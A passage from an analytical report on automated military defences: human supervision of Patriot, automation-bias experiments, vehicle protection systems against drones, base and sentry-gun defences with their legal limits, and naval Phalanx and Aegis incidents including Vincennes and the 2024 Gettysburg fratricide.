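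It is also unclear how much better a more sceptical crew could have done. In the first of the two losses, the crew had under 10 seconds to decide according to Hawley, but about a minute according to the British inquiry. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A well-trained crew might have used a minute to ask another unit about the track, but with 10 seconds it would have had to rely on what was already on the screen.

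### Human control across 28 systems

Bode and Watts looked for the same problems beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems using manufacturers' publicity, government fact sheets, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases. They recorded how quickly each system can respond and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much a person could contribute. They then studied five mistaken shoot-downs between 1988 and 2020, three of airliners and two of military jets.

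Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had given operators a role that was both minimal and extremely complex, though no single upgrade took control away from them. The operators mostly watch, but they are supposed to spot an error within seconds in a process they can barely see into. Bode and Watts also argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly agreeing to it.

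The catalogue relies on public sources, and manufacturers may exaggerate what a system can do, while governments rarely publish failed tests. A bigger problem is that all five cases ended in a wrong shot, so they cannot show how often supervisors prevent one. The cases also don't all point to too much automation. On USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew misread data that the ship's computer had recorded correctly. A person may have made the mistake when an Iranian missile system destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them.

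In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, took a more favourable view of Phalanx and Iron Dome. It considered that both seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions instead of people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts's evidence mainly casts doubt on the override. Limits on targets and areas can still work when nobody has time to intervene, so the override may be the weakest of the three safeguards, even if a government presents it as the main one.

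### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice that was right or wrong at random and could change their answer.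 The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth there was no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching varied with their background in the subject (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle range and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, switching measures overconfidence only indirectly, because it was the right choice whenever the advice corrected a mistake.

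In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and measured responses to good and bad advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both.

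Both groups appeared to reject correct advice (in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public) much more often than they followed wrong advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this result. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four-ninths of all these rounds included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. Random advice would contradict the first answer in half of these, or about 262, but the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count many trials in which correct advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to reject. This affects the comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice less, because the extra trials dilute both groups' figures in about the same way.

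Conditions in both experiments were very different from a night shift in a Patriot control station. Participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's, which is probably the best protection against copying it. A supervisor in automatic mode sees the computer's classification first and has to object in time. The tasks were also too short to test the effects of hours of boredom, and neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when the machine gives no alert. The results do show that people's reliance on a machine varies with their background and with what they know about its reliability, so it is at least partly open to change.

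### When the person is the weaker part

Montgomery argues for trusting the machine more. People without automation also misjudge targets, especially when they are frightened, tired or busy with another fight, and the navy's inquiry into the Vincennes disaster concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Software applies the same criteria at the end of a watch as at the beginning. Hawley criticizes Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against saturation attacks, where operators who supervise too closely can impede the system.

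Applying criteria consistently helps only if they are right, because a faulty criterion produces the same mistake every time. The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust its computer, while the Patriot crews would have done better to distrust theirs, so neither case supports a general rule about whether operators should trust the computer.

The same supervisor can be useful in one place and harmful in another. Suppose the supervisor stops half of all mistaken engagements but also one in ten correct ones. In the earlier example with 10 hostile and 10,000 friendly tracks, the supervisor saves five of the 10 friendly craft that the system would hit and lets about one more missile through. With only 100 friendly tracks, the supervisor saves an average of 0.05 friendly craft and still lets about one more missile through.

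To find out which error is more common in practice, a military would need to record what the software recommended, what the person did and what the object turned out to be, including every time nobody fired. Accident inquiries cannot supply this record because they miss the mistaken shots that somebody prevented. Simulators could provide a fairer comparison. Crews would face the same mix of threats and friendly aircraft in semi-automatic mode, in automatic mode with a supervisor, and with no supervisor, after long quiet watches and with faults inserted at unpredictable times. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

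### Remedies for weak supervision

Training for judgement has the most support from specialists, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases until they know when the system tends to be wrong. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two losses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. In a later test of new Patriot software, mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. Hawley blames poor preparation of the test crews, so the test is evidence against inadequate training more than against training for judgement. The West Point results are encouraging, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that very short courses might make wary beginners overconfident.

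A display that shows why the computer classified a track as hostile would give crews something specific to check. For example, it could show that the only evidence against an aircraft was a missing IFF reply. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, while designs that prompted people to verify the answer independently worked best. Bode and Watts likewise want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's own output. The Army tried to give Patriot crews a fuller picture with a new battalion command post modelled on the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser. It was part of the same disappointing test, but because the crews were poorly trained, the result is weak evidence of whether the command post helped.

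A "hold fire" default prevents launches until someone acts, but it works only if everyone understands which action releases the weapon. After the first loss in 2003, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look at each target. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused a launch, and the missile destroyed an American fighter. A separate fire command would have been safer than a readiness setting that could also trigger a launch. Waiting for someone to act also takes time, which a ship facing a fast sea-skimming missile may not have.

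Narrowing the zones and target criteria doesn't require anyone to react quickly, so it is the most promising remedy when there is almost no time to decide. It reduces the number of friendly craft the system could hit, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much that matters. But threats that come from outside the zone or don't match the criteria will get through. Someone must also update the limits as the ship moves or the air routes change.

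Shorter watches may well help with boredom, but Hawley reports no trial of them with Patriot crews. They require more trained people, and each change of watch puts someone at the console who has not seen what happened in the last few hours. They also do not correct misplaced trust, because a well-rested operator who believes the computer is always right has no reason to intervene.

### A test of whether control is real

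Official descriptions of human control often show only that somebody was present. Hawley observed that the American requirement for "positive human control" could in practice mean little more than a person sitting at the console. It is more useful to ask whether that person could have reached a different decision with the display and time available.

A tank crew facing a single rocket has no time to decide differently from the system, so any real control lies in the decision to switch it on. The supervisor of a ship's gun with a six-second response time can almost never decide differently either. A Patriot crew with a minute could have done so in principle, but not if its only information came from the computer and its training had taught it never to doubt that information. Armed forces can test their crews by inserting false tracks and realistic attacks into exercises without warning. If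 a crew lets the system fire at both, its supervision has made no difference.

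## How vehicles, bases and borders are defended automatically

Automatic defences on land work in more crowded surroundings than those at sea. Soldiers walk beside the tank that a protection system guards, homes lie under the path of shells fired to defend a base, and the person who sets off a border alarm may be a soldier, a farmer or a refugee. Walls, trees and hills can hide any of them from sensors until they are close. This matters more for sentry guns, which aim at people, than for vehicle protection systems and base defences, which aim at munitions. A computer can pick out a munition by its speed and path, but these reveal very little about who a person is.

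### Active protection on vehicles

An active protection system tries to destroy a rocket or missile just before it hits the vehicle. The best known is Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael. Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* describes four radar antennas around the turret, which cover every direction, and two rotating launchers. When the radar detects a projectile, the computer calculates its path. Trophy does not fire if the projectile is going to miss, according to Army Recognition's *Israel's Rafael upgrades its Trophy active protection system to counter kamikaze drones*. Otherwise it turns a launcher toward the projectile and fires. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that such countermeasures can set off the warhead too early, break its casing or tilt it so that it penetrates less armour.

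Defence systems that react faster can stop missiles fired from closer range. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the first figure probably allows for other delays too. The difference matters most in cities, where an attacker can fire from across a street.

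Israel has used the Trophy system to protect armoured vehicles since 2011. Its forces reported far fewer losses of these vehicles in Gaza in 2014 than in Lebanon in 2006, and Boulanin and Verbruggen credit Trophy. The two wars had different enemies and terrain, so the comparison cannot show how much Trophy contributed. Trophy cannot stop the solid metal darts that tank guns fire, and it weighs about 500 kilograms, which could slow a lighter vehicle.

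Armies accept these limits mainly because the system protects crews, and because a vehicle that can stop missiles needs less heavy armour. European Security & Defence's *Countering the drone threat to heavy armour* (2026) reports that the German and Norwegian armies are buying Trophy for their new Leopard 2A8 tanks. Israel has begun fitting a lighter system, Iron Fist, to its wheeled Eitan troop carriers, according to Globes' *IDF unveils Eitan APC protected by Iron Fist* (2026).

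Trophy also estimates the shooter's position, and a Merkava tank's turret can automatically turn to face that position, which can help the crew to fire back (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *Operation Roaring Lion*). Firing at the missile team would be a separate engagement, against people.

### Drones that attack from above

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often into the thin armour on top of a vehicle. They fly much more slowly than rockets. Cranny-Evans writes that Trophy's original radars filter out slow objects and might not detect drones at all. Such filters keep a system from firing at birds and debris, so lowering the speed threshold causes more false alarms.

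Rafael said in 2024 that an upgrade had closed the gap, and showed a video of Trophy destroying a drone above a turret, according to Defense News' *Trophy vehicle defense system gets top attack upgrade* (2024). It is unclear how many Israeli vehicles have the upgrade. Defence Industry Europe's *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features* reports that in 2026 Rafael's European joint venture began offering a second radar that it says is better at tracking many slow targets. The offer suggests the standard radar was still a weakness.

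Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploited this weakness in the spring of 2026. At first the only evidence was its own videos, which stopped at the moment of impact. A senior Israeli officer told Altman (2026), in *Hezbollah Ramping Up FPV Drone Attacks On IDF In Lebanon*, that some hits were probably real but the clips did not prove "consistent effectiveness or system failure". On 1 May, Hezbollah released footage from a second drone that showed a Merkava tank's ammunition exploding. The Washington Examiner's *Hezbollah scores first confirmed Merkava tank kill with an FPV drone* (2026) counts this as the first confirmed loss. In its *Special Report* (2026), the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, counted more than 80 drones launched at Israeli forces over several weeks. About 15 hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian.

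Vehicle protection could not have prevented all of these deaths. On 26 April a drone killed one soldier and wounded six others while they were repairing their tank (Fabian, 2026, *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones*). Jamming did not help either, because many of Hezbollah's drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures by August, but drones were still wounding its soldiers, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026).

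Russian engineers designed Arena-M, another vehicle system, to stop rockets and missiles, and reportedly adapted it to drones in 2025. In late July 2026, Russia attacked near Dobropillia in eastern Ukraine with seven to nine tanks, at least one of which carried Arena-M. In *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*, Vranic and Barton judged from Ukrainian footage that the system had probably destroyed an approaching drone. Other drones appear to have destroyed the tank later.

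According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's tank shield shot down seven drones* (2026), a Ukrainian drone specialist who spoke to the unit involved said that Arena-M stopped seven drones before it ran out of ammunition. The figure is more believable because he had no reason to flatter a Russian weapon, but it covers only one tank. The Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, acknowledged in *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026) that there was no general data yet on how Arena-M performs in battle.

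Accounts differ on how many more drones Ukraine needed because of the system. Euromaidan Press reports that crews needed 15 to 20 drones to destroy each tank, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026) reports that the number rose by 15 to 20. Crissy puts the price of Hezbollah's drones at $300 to $400 each. At that price, 20 drones would cost at most $8,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a tank.

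Ammunition limits how many drones the Arena-M system can stop. A pro-Kremlin blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War put its full load at 12 rounds, so even if it never missed, it would run out after 12 drones, whether or not a person decided when to fire. Slow drones may also leave time for a person to decide. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes almost 17 seconds to cover 500 metres, while a rocket-propelled grenade takes less than two. If a radar can detect drones that far away, the case for automatic fire depends much more on how many arrive together than on their speed.

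### Danger to people beside the vehicle

A countermeasure that explodes next to a tank can hit the soldiers the tank supports. Army Recognition lists this as a limitation of Trophy. Centrum.cz's *Arena-M má chránit ruské tanky T-90M i před Javelinem shora* repeats a Ukrainian outlet's warning that Arena-M can injure or kill anyone within 50 metres. The outlet is partisan and the distance uncertain, but the problem would be serious for Russia, because its tanks' main job in assaults is to carry infantry closer to Ukrainian lines. The same article says Israel has largely solved the problem for Trophy, partly by training soldiers how to move around tanks.

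Civilians have no such training. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but they caution that little was known about its effects because armies had rarely used such systems. Concern for civilians and friendly troops was one reason the United States, a pioneer of the technology, had not fielded it by 2017.

A crew can switch the system off when people are close by, but this leaves the vehicle exposed. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if the link to its operator fails, which puts the safety of bystanders ahead of protecting the vehicle. Another approach is to change the interceptor. In October 2026 Israel Aerospace Industries introduced HawkGuard, which stops drones without using an explosive warhead, according to Israel National News' *IAI unveils new drone interception system* (2026). This should reduce the number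 of fragments, although the drone's own explosives will still detonate or fall somewhere.

### Defending bases against rockets and mortar shells

Gravity and air resistance determine the path of a mortar shell once it leaves the tube, and of an unguided rocket once it has burned its fuel. A base's defence system uses this to predict where either one will land.

1. A radar measures several points on the path as the shell climbs.
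2. A computer fits a curve through the points and extends it to the ground.
3. The computer compares the predicted impact point with a map of the protected area.
4. If the shell will land inside, the system sounds an alarm there and prepares to fire. It ignores shells that will land where they can do no harm.
5. The system checks that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, and then shoots.

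The predicted impact point is never exact. Without air resistance, a shell lands at a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed, *θ* its launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A shell launched at 200 metres a second and 45 degrees would land about 4.1 kilometres away after 29 seconds. If the radar overestimates the speed by 1%, the predicted distance increases by 2%, or roughly 80 metres. When shells are heading for the edge of a base, the system must therefore either fire at some that would have missed or ignore some that will hit.

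The American system is called Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM), and its gun is the land version of the Phalanx. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, an evaluation by the Pentagon's testing office, reports that troops in Iraq received the warning equipment in February 2005 and the first gun that May. The office found the system very effective in reducing casualties. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, dates the first interception to March 2006 and the hundredth to March 2008. Over a slightly longer period, the system gave more than 1,500 local warnings. These may have saved more people than the gun did, and a false warning only sends soldiers into a shelter for a few minutes. According to DefenceTalk (2008), the programme's director said that the system had automatically cancelled some engagements to protect friendly aircraft.

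These figures do not give a success rate because they omit how many shells the gun fired at. Army Recognition states that C-RAM could stop 70% to 80% of the rockets and shells within its range. However, the same page says the system arrived in Iraq in late 2006, which is later than its first interception, so the page is a weak source for the percentage too.

An interception rate can depend heavily on which rockets are counted. Militants fired five rockets at Kabul airport in August 2021, and C-RAM destroyed one, according to Defense Daily. Three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without hurting anyone. C-RAM therefore intercepted one rocket in five, or one in two if the three that fell outside were never a threat to the airfield.

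Shots that miss their target can endanger people below. The ship-based Phalanx fires solid tungsten darts, which mostly fall into the sea. The land version fires shells that self-destruct in the air, as The War Zone's *Centurion's Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* explains. At 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, a three-second burst fires 150 to 225 shells. If 1% failed to explode, a rate chosen only for illustration, about two live shells would land in the surrounding neighbourhood after each burst. The law therefore matters even when the target is a rocket. International humanitarian law requires feasible precautions to spare civilians, which for a base defence could include self-destructing ammunition and directions in which the gun may not fire.

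Predicting the impact point works poorly against drones, because a drone can turn. C-RAM then loses its best reason for holding fire and must identify the object instead. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* reports that American forces relied heavily on the system against militia drones in Baghdad in 2026. Israel has begun deploying a laser, Or Eitan, against rockets, mortar shells and drones, according to i24NEWS's *IDF 2.0*. A laser scatters no shells, but debris from the target still falls.

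### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a turret that monitors a strip of ground and can shoot at people in it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which guarded the border with Gaza. Ordinary and infrared cameras scan the strip, and software checks the images for the heat and movement of a human body. With the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, an operator then takes control, speaks to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to fire.

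DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to perform every step by itself, including the spoken warning. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added modes. In the strictest, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then orders the shot. Another lets the gun fire by itself under human supervision, and a third lets it fire unsupervised. DODAAM said all its customers at the time had set the gun to the strictest mode, but Boulanin and Verbruggen cite only the company for this.

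Sources disagree about the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, writes that it guards the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea and that its operators can switch it to automatic. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it can only alert an operator, that South Korea never placed it in the zone, and that it had left service by 2017. They argue that it was never placed there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone, but this is weak evidence, since Hall mentions landmines there. Their account of the gun's modes is more detailed than Hall's but relies on press reports, and Hall gives no source for the automatic setting. The gun may have had an automatic setting that its users never chose. Neither account describes a Korean gun firing at a person without approval.

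Lack of time is a poor reason for using such a setting. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 2.2 kilometres away at night. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second would take about 24 minutes to cover that distance, and even a runner emerging from cover 200 metres away would take about 40 seconds to reach the gun. An operator could use that time to look, issue a warning and ask a superior.

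### Why people are harder to identify than munitions

A rocket flying at a tank is a threat whoever fired it, but a person walking toward a fence may be an enemy soldier, a smuggler or a child, all of whom give off heat and move. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that the three sentry guns cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The false alarm rate in the earlier calculation is therefore close to 100% for civilians who enter the strip, and the share of mistakes depends entirely on who walks in. If one infiltrator and three refugees cross in a year, an automatic gun that shoots everyone it detects is wrong in three cases out of four.

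Even when a sentry gun correctly identifies a soldier, firing may be illegal, because the law of war forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform, which would classify a defecting enemy soldier as a target. Systems that fire only at munitions do not have to make these judgements about their targets, because munitions cannot surrender or be wounded.

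Lawyers disagree on whether a sentry gun could ever lawfully fire by itself. Some consider it unlawful in every case because the gun cannot recognise civilians or weigh the harm to them. Others would allow it where commanders can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances justify force, as in the Demilitarized Zone. This second argument relies on an assumption about who is in the area instead of identification by the gun. It is much weaker for soldiers who want to surrender, because they may be the very people who enter such an area.

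### Mines and the proposal to ban weapons that target people

States already have rules for landmines, the oldest automatic weapon on land. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. It does not cover mines designed for vehicles or those that a soldier detonates by command. Older rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states tightened in 1996, let armies keep anti-personnel mines if they fence, mark and watch the minefield, or if the mines self-destruct and deactivate after a set time.

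Matthew Bolton, a political scientist whom Hall interviewed, sees the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as evidence of international opposition to "automated, victim-activated killing" in general. The treaty's text is narrower and does not cover guns that fire bullets. It has also lost members. Hall counted 162 countries in 2015, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since withdrawn to strengthen their defences. David Akerson, a lawyer, argued to Hall that sentry robots have an advantage over mines, because an army can remove all its robots after a war while mines stay in the ground. A sentry gun can also warn people and wait for an operator. Most of these advantages do not require the gun to fire by itself.

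In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting those that target objects. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban. The Red Cross proposal would prohibit using a sentry gun in automatic mode but allow its use if an operator approved each shot. Trophy and C-RAM could stay in service within limits.

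The line between objects and people is clear for a mortar shell but less clear for a truck or a crewed aircraft, because destroying it kills whoever is inside. Opponents can also argue that frightened sentries shoot innocent people too, and that a machine might eventually do better. The existing guns give little reason to expect this, since they identify a human shape and hardly anything else about the person.

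### Long borders and small crossings

States buy sentry guns mainly to save manpower. A camera does not get tired, and a gun controlled from a bunker keeps its operator out of danger. The savings are smaller if every gun needs its own crew, as the SGR-A1 reportedly did, with an operator and a commander for each robot. However, one team could watch many guns on a quiet border, where alarms that need a decision should be rare. Keeping a person in the loop would then require few extra soldiers. Only a mass crossing, which could be an invasion or a crowd of refugees, would overwhelm the team.

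Small crossings happen even on the most heavily guarded borders. In June 2024 about 20 North Korean soldiers, some carrying tools, crossed the dividing line inside the Demilitarized Zone. South Korean troops broadcast a warning and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back. South Korea's military concluded that they had probably crossed by mistake. An automatic gun programmed to shoot anyone who ignored a spoken warning might have killed several of them before any officer considered that the crossing might be a mistake.

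## How ships defend themselves automatically

Bystanders are a smaller problem for a warship than for a tank or a border post, because nobody lives around it and the most urgent targets are missiles. Navies began to automate their last defences after October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. According to the weapons reference site NavWeaps, fleets had until then prepared mainly for attacks by crewed aircraft and had no defence against a small, low-flying missile. The automatic gun that the US Navy developed in response has had a few accidents. But in both the deadliest mistake at sea, in 1988, and the best documented recent one, in 2024, a captain decided to fire long-range missiles.

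### The layers of a ship's defence

A large warship has several defences that work at different distances. Long-range missiles, such as the American Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), can destroy aircraft and missiles tens of kilometres away. Short-range missiles, such as Sea Sparrow and the Rolling Airframe Missile, engage whatever gets past them, and a rapid-fire gun such as Phalanx covers the last kilometre or two. Bath (2020), in a Johns Hopkins University technical journal, distinguishes these "hard kill" weapons from "soft kill" measures, which deceive the attacker. A ship can jam a missile's radar or launch chaff, a cloud of fine metallic strips that looks like a ship on radar. A decoy launched by mistake seldom hurts anyone, so automating decoys is less risky than automating weapons.

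American aircraft carriers and landing ships use the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) to coordinate the shorter-range layers of their defences. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) gives the system's goal as a "leak-proof" and affordable defence against cruise missiles. According to a training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system either recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires, jams and launches decoys by itself.

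Suppose a ship has three layers of defence, and each stops four out of five missiles that reach it. If the layers fail independently, one missile in 125 gets through. In practice the layers share radars, electrical power and a crew. They also all depend on somebody having decided that an attack is possible, and if a wrong judgement keeps all three switched off, every missile gets through.

### How the Phalanx gun corrects its own aim

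Phalanx is the layer in which a person does least. Its makers designed it for responses faster than human reaction times, as Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains. NavWeaps describes the engagement in roughly these steps:

1. A search radar that turns 90 times a minute picks up an object about 10 nautical miles away, and the computer starts a track.
2. The computer applies the three tests of path and speed described earlier, and can rank up to six threats by urgency.
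3. At about five miles, a second radar locks on to the most urgent one.
4. At about two miles, the gun opens fire.
5. The second radar now follows the stream of bullets as well as the target. The computer measures the gap between them and turns the gun to close it.
6. The gun stops when the target disappears from the radar, or when it suddenly changes speed and direction because it is breaking up. The computer then moves on to the next threat.

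The fifth step is the "closed loop". An ordinary gun has to predict where its target will be, and any error in the prediction affects every shot. Phalanx measures its own misses and corrects them within the same burst. According to NavWeaps, the third bullet is usually on target. If so, the gun must be well aimed before the loop makes any correction, because at 75 rounds a second the first bullet has travelled only about 30 metres when the third leaves the barrel, and there is not yet a miss to measure.

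A missile flying at 300 metres a second would reach the ship about 62 seconds after being detected 10 miles away, and 12 seconds after the gun opens fire. At 900 metres a second, these times fall to 21 and four seconds. A crew could switch the gun off in a minute, but Phalanx does not help them decide whether they should. It does not read IFF replies, so it treats a friendly aircraft that passes the three tests the same way as a missile.

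Trials have mostly tested whether the Phalanx gun can hit missiles. During development it shot down every missile the Navy fired at an old destroyer, and in 1977 it picked out small targets close to islands despite heavy jamming. These results are good evidence that Phalanx works against missiles, but not that it is safe around friendly aircraft.

### Aegis and the rules a captain sets beforehand

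Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a far larger area. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The crew enters if-then rules in advance, called doctrine statements, which determine how much of this runs without a further order.

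Under a hypothetical rule, a ship automatically engages any track that is approaching, is within 30 kilometres, flies faster than 200 metres a second and lower than 100 metres, and gives no friendly IFF reply. The captain sets the limits and decides when the rule is active and whether a match leads to a launch or only to a recommendation.

Small changes to such a rule can put different people in danger. A fighter coming in to land on a carrier might fly at 150 metres a second and a height of 600 metres. That is too slow and too high to meet the rule's conditions, so the ship would not fire on it even if its IFF were broken. Now suppose that slow attack drones threaten the ship, and the captain lowers the minimum speed to 50 metres a second and raises the maximum height to 1,000 metres. The fighter now meets both conditions, and only a working IFF would prevent the ship from firing on it.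 A second safeguard that does not depend on IFF, such as a protected corridor for returning aircraft, would restore some of the lost safety.

### Stark and Vincennes

Several defences failed together when an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. The crew had left the Phalanx gun on standby. According to NavWeaps, the chaff launchers were also not armed, and the aircraft was in a blind spot of the radar that guided the ship's own missiles. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and nobody in charge had treated the aircraft as a likely attacker. The Navy's inquiry mainly blamed the ship's leaders for its lack of readiness. Phalanx's automatic mode might have saved the crew, but the Persian Gulf was full of friendly and civilian aircraft, which is one reason for a captain to keep such a gun switched off.

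On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, on a route that passed overhead. The people watching the ship's display thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack, an analyst named Wills told Texas Standard. The captain ordered two missiles fired. The Navy's inquiry found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian code.

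Aegis tracked the aircraft automatically and correctly that day, but people classified it and decided to fire. The inquiry suggested that stress had led the crew to distort the data until it fitted the attack they expected. The attack on the Stark was recent, and its obvious lesson was to shoot sooner. Applying the lesson of one disaster can lead a captain to make the opposite mistake, which is a reason to base the threshold for firing on the local traffic and threat instead of the last disaster.

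### The Phalanx gun in 1991, 1996 and 2024

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff to decoy it. A few miles away, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, without injuring anyone, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. NavWeaps attributes the burst to a malfunction but does not identify the fault. That is plausible, because chaff drifts with the wind and should fail the speed test. The accident also shows that one ship's automatic defence can react to another's. Phalanx rounds are effective to 1.5 kilometres but can fly 5.5 kilometres, so the gun can endanger ships that are much too far away for it to protect.

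In the second accident, on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for its gunnery practice. The gun's radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected safely. According to NavWeaps, a review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the A-6 was out of the way.

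USS Gravely's engagement on 30 January 2024 is the main public example of the gun working in combat, though one interception is not enough to establish a success rate. At the speed Schuster estimated, about 270 metres a second, a missile that broke up four seconds from the ship was roughly 1.1 kilometres away. It would have crossed the gun's effective range in under six seconds. No captain could have assessed the missile afresh in that time, so the important decisions were the earlier ones that had made the gun ready to fire.

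### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The Navy published a redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

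On the evening of 21 December, the carrier USS Truman launched its group's first strike on Houthi positions in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air and missile defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla, reports that the carrier's aviators could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defence staff at the rehearsal. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the fighters defending the group.

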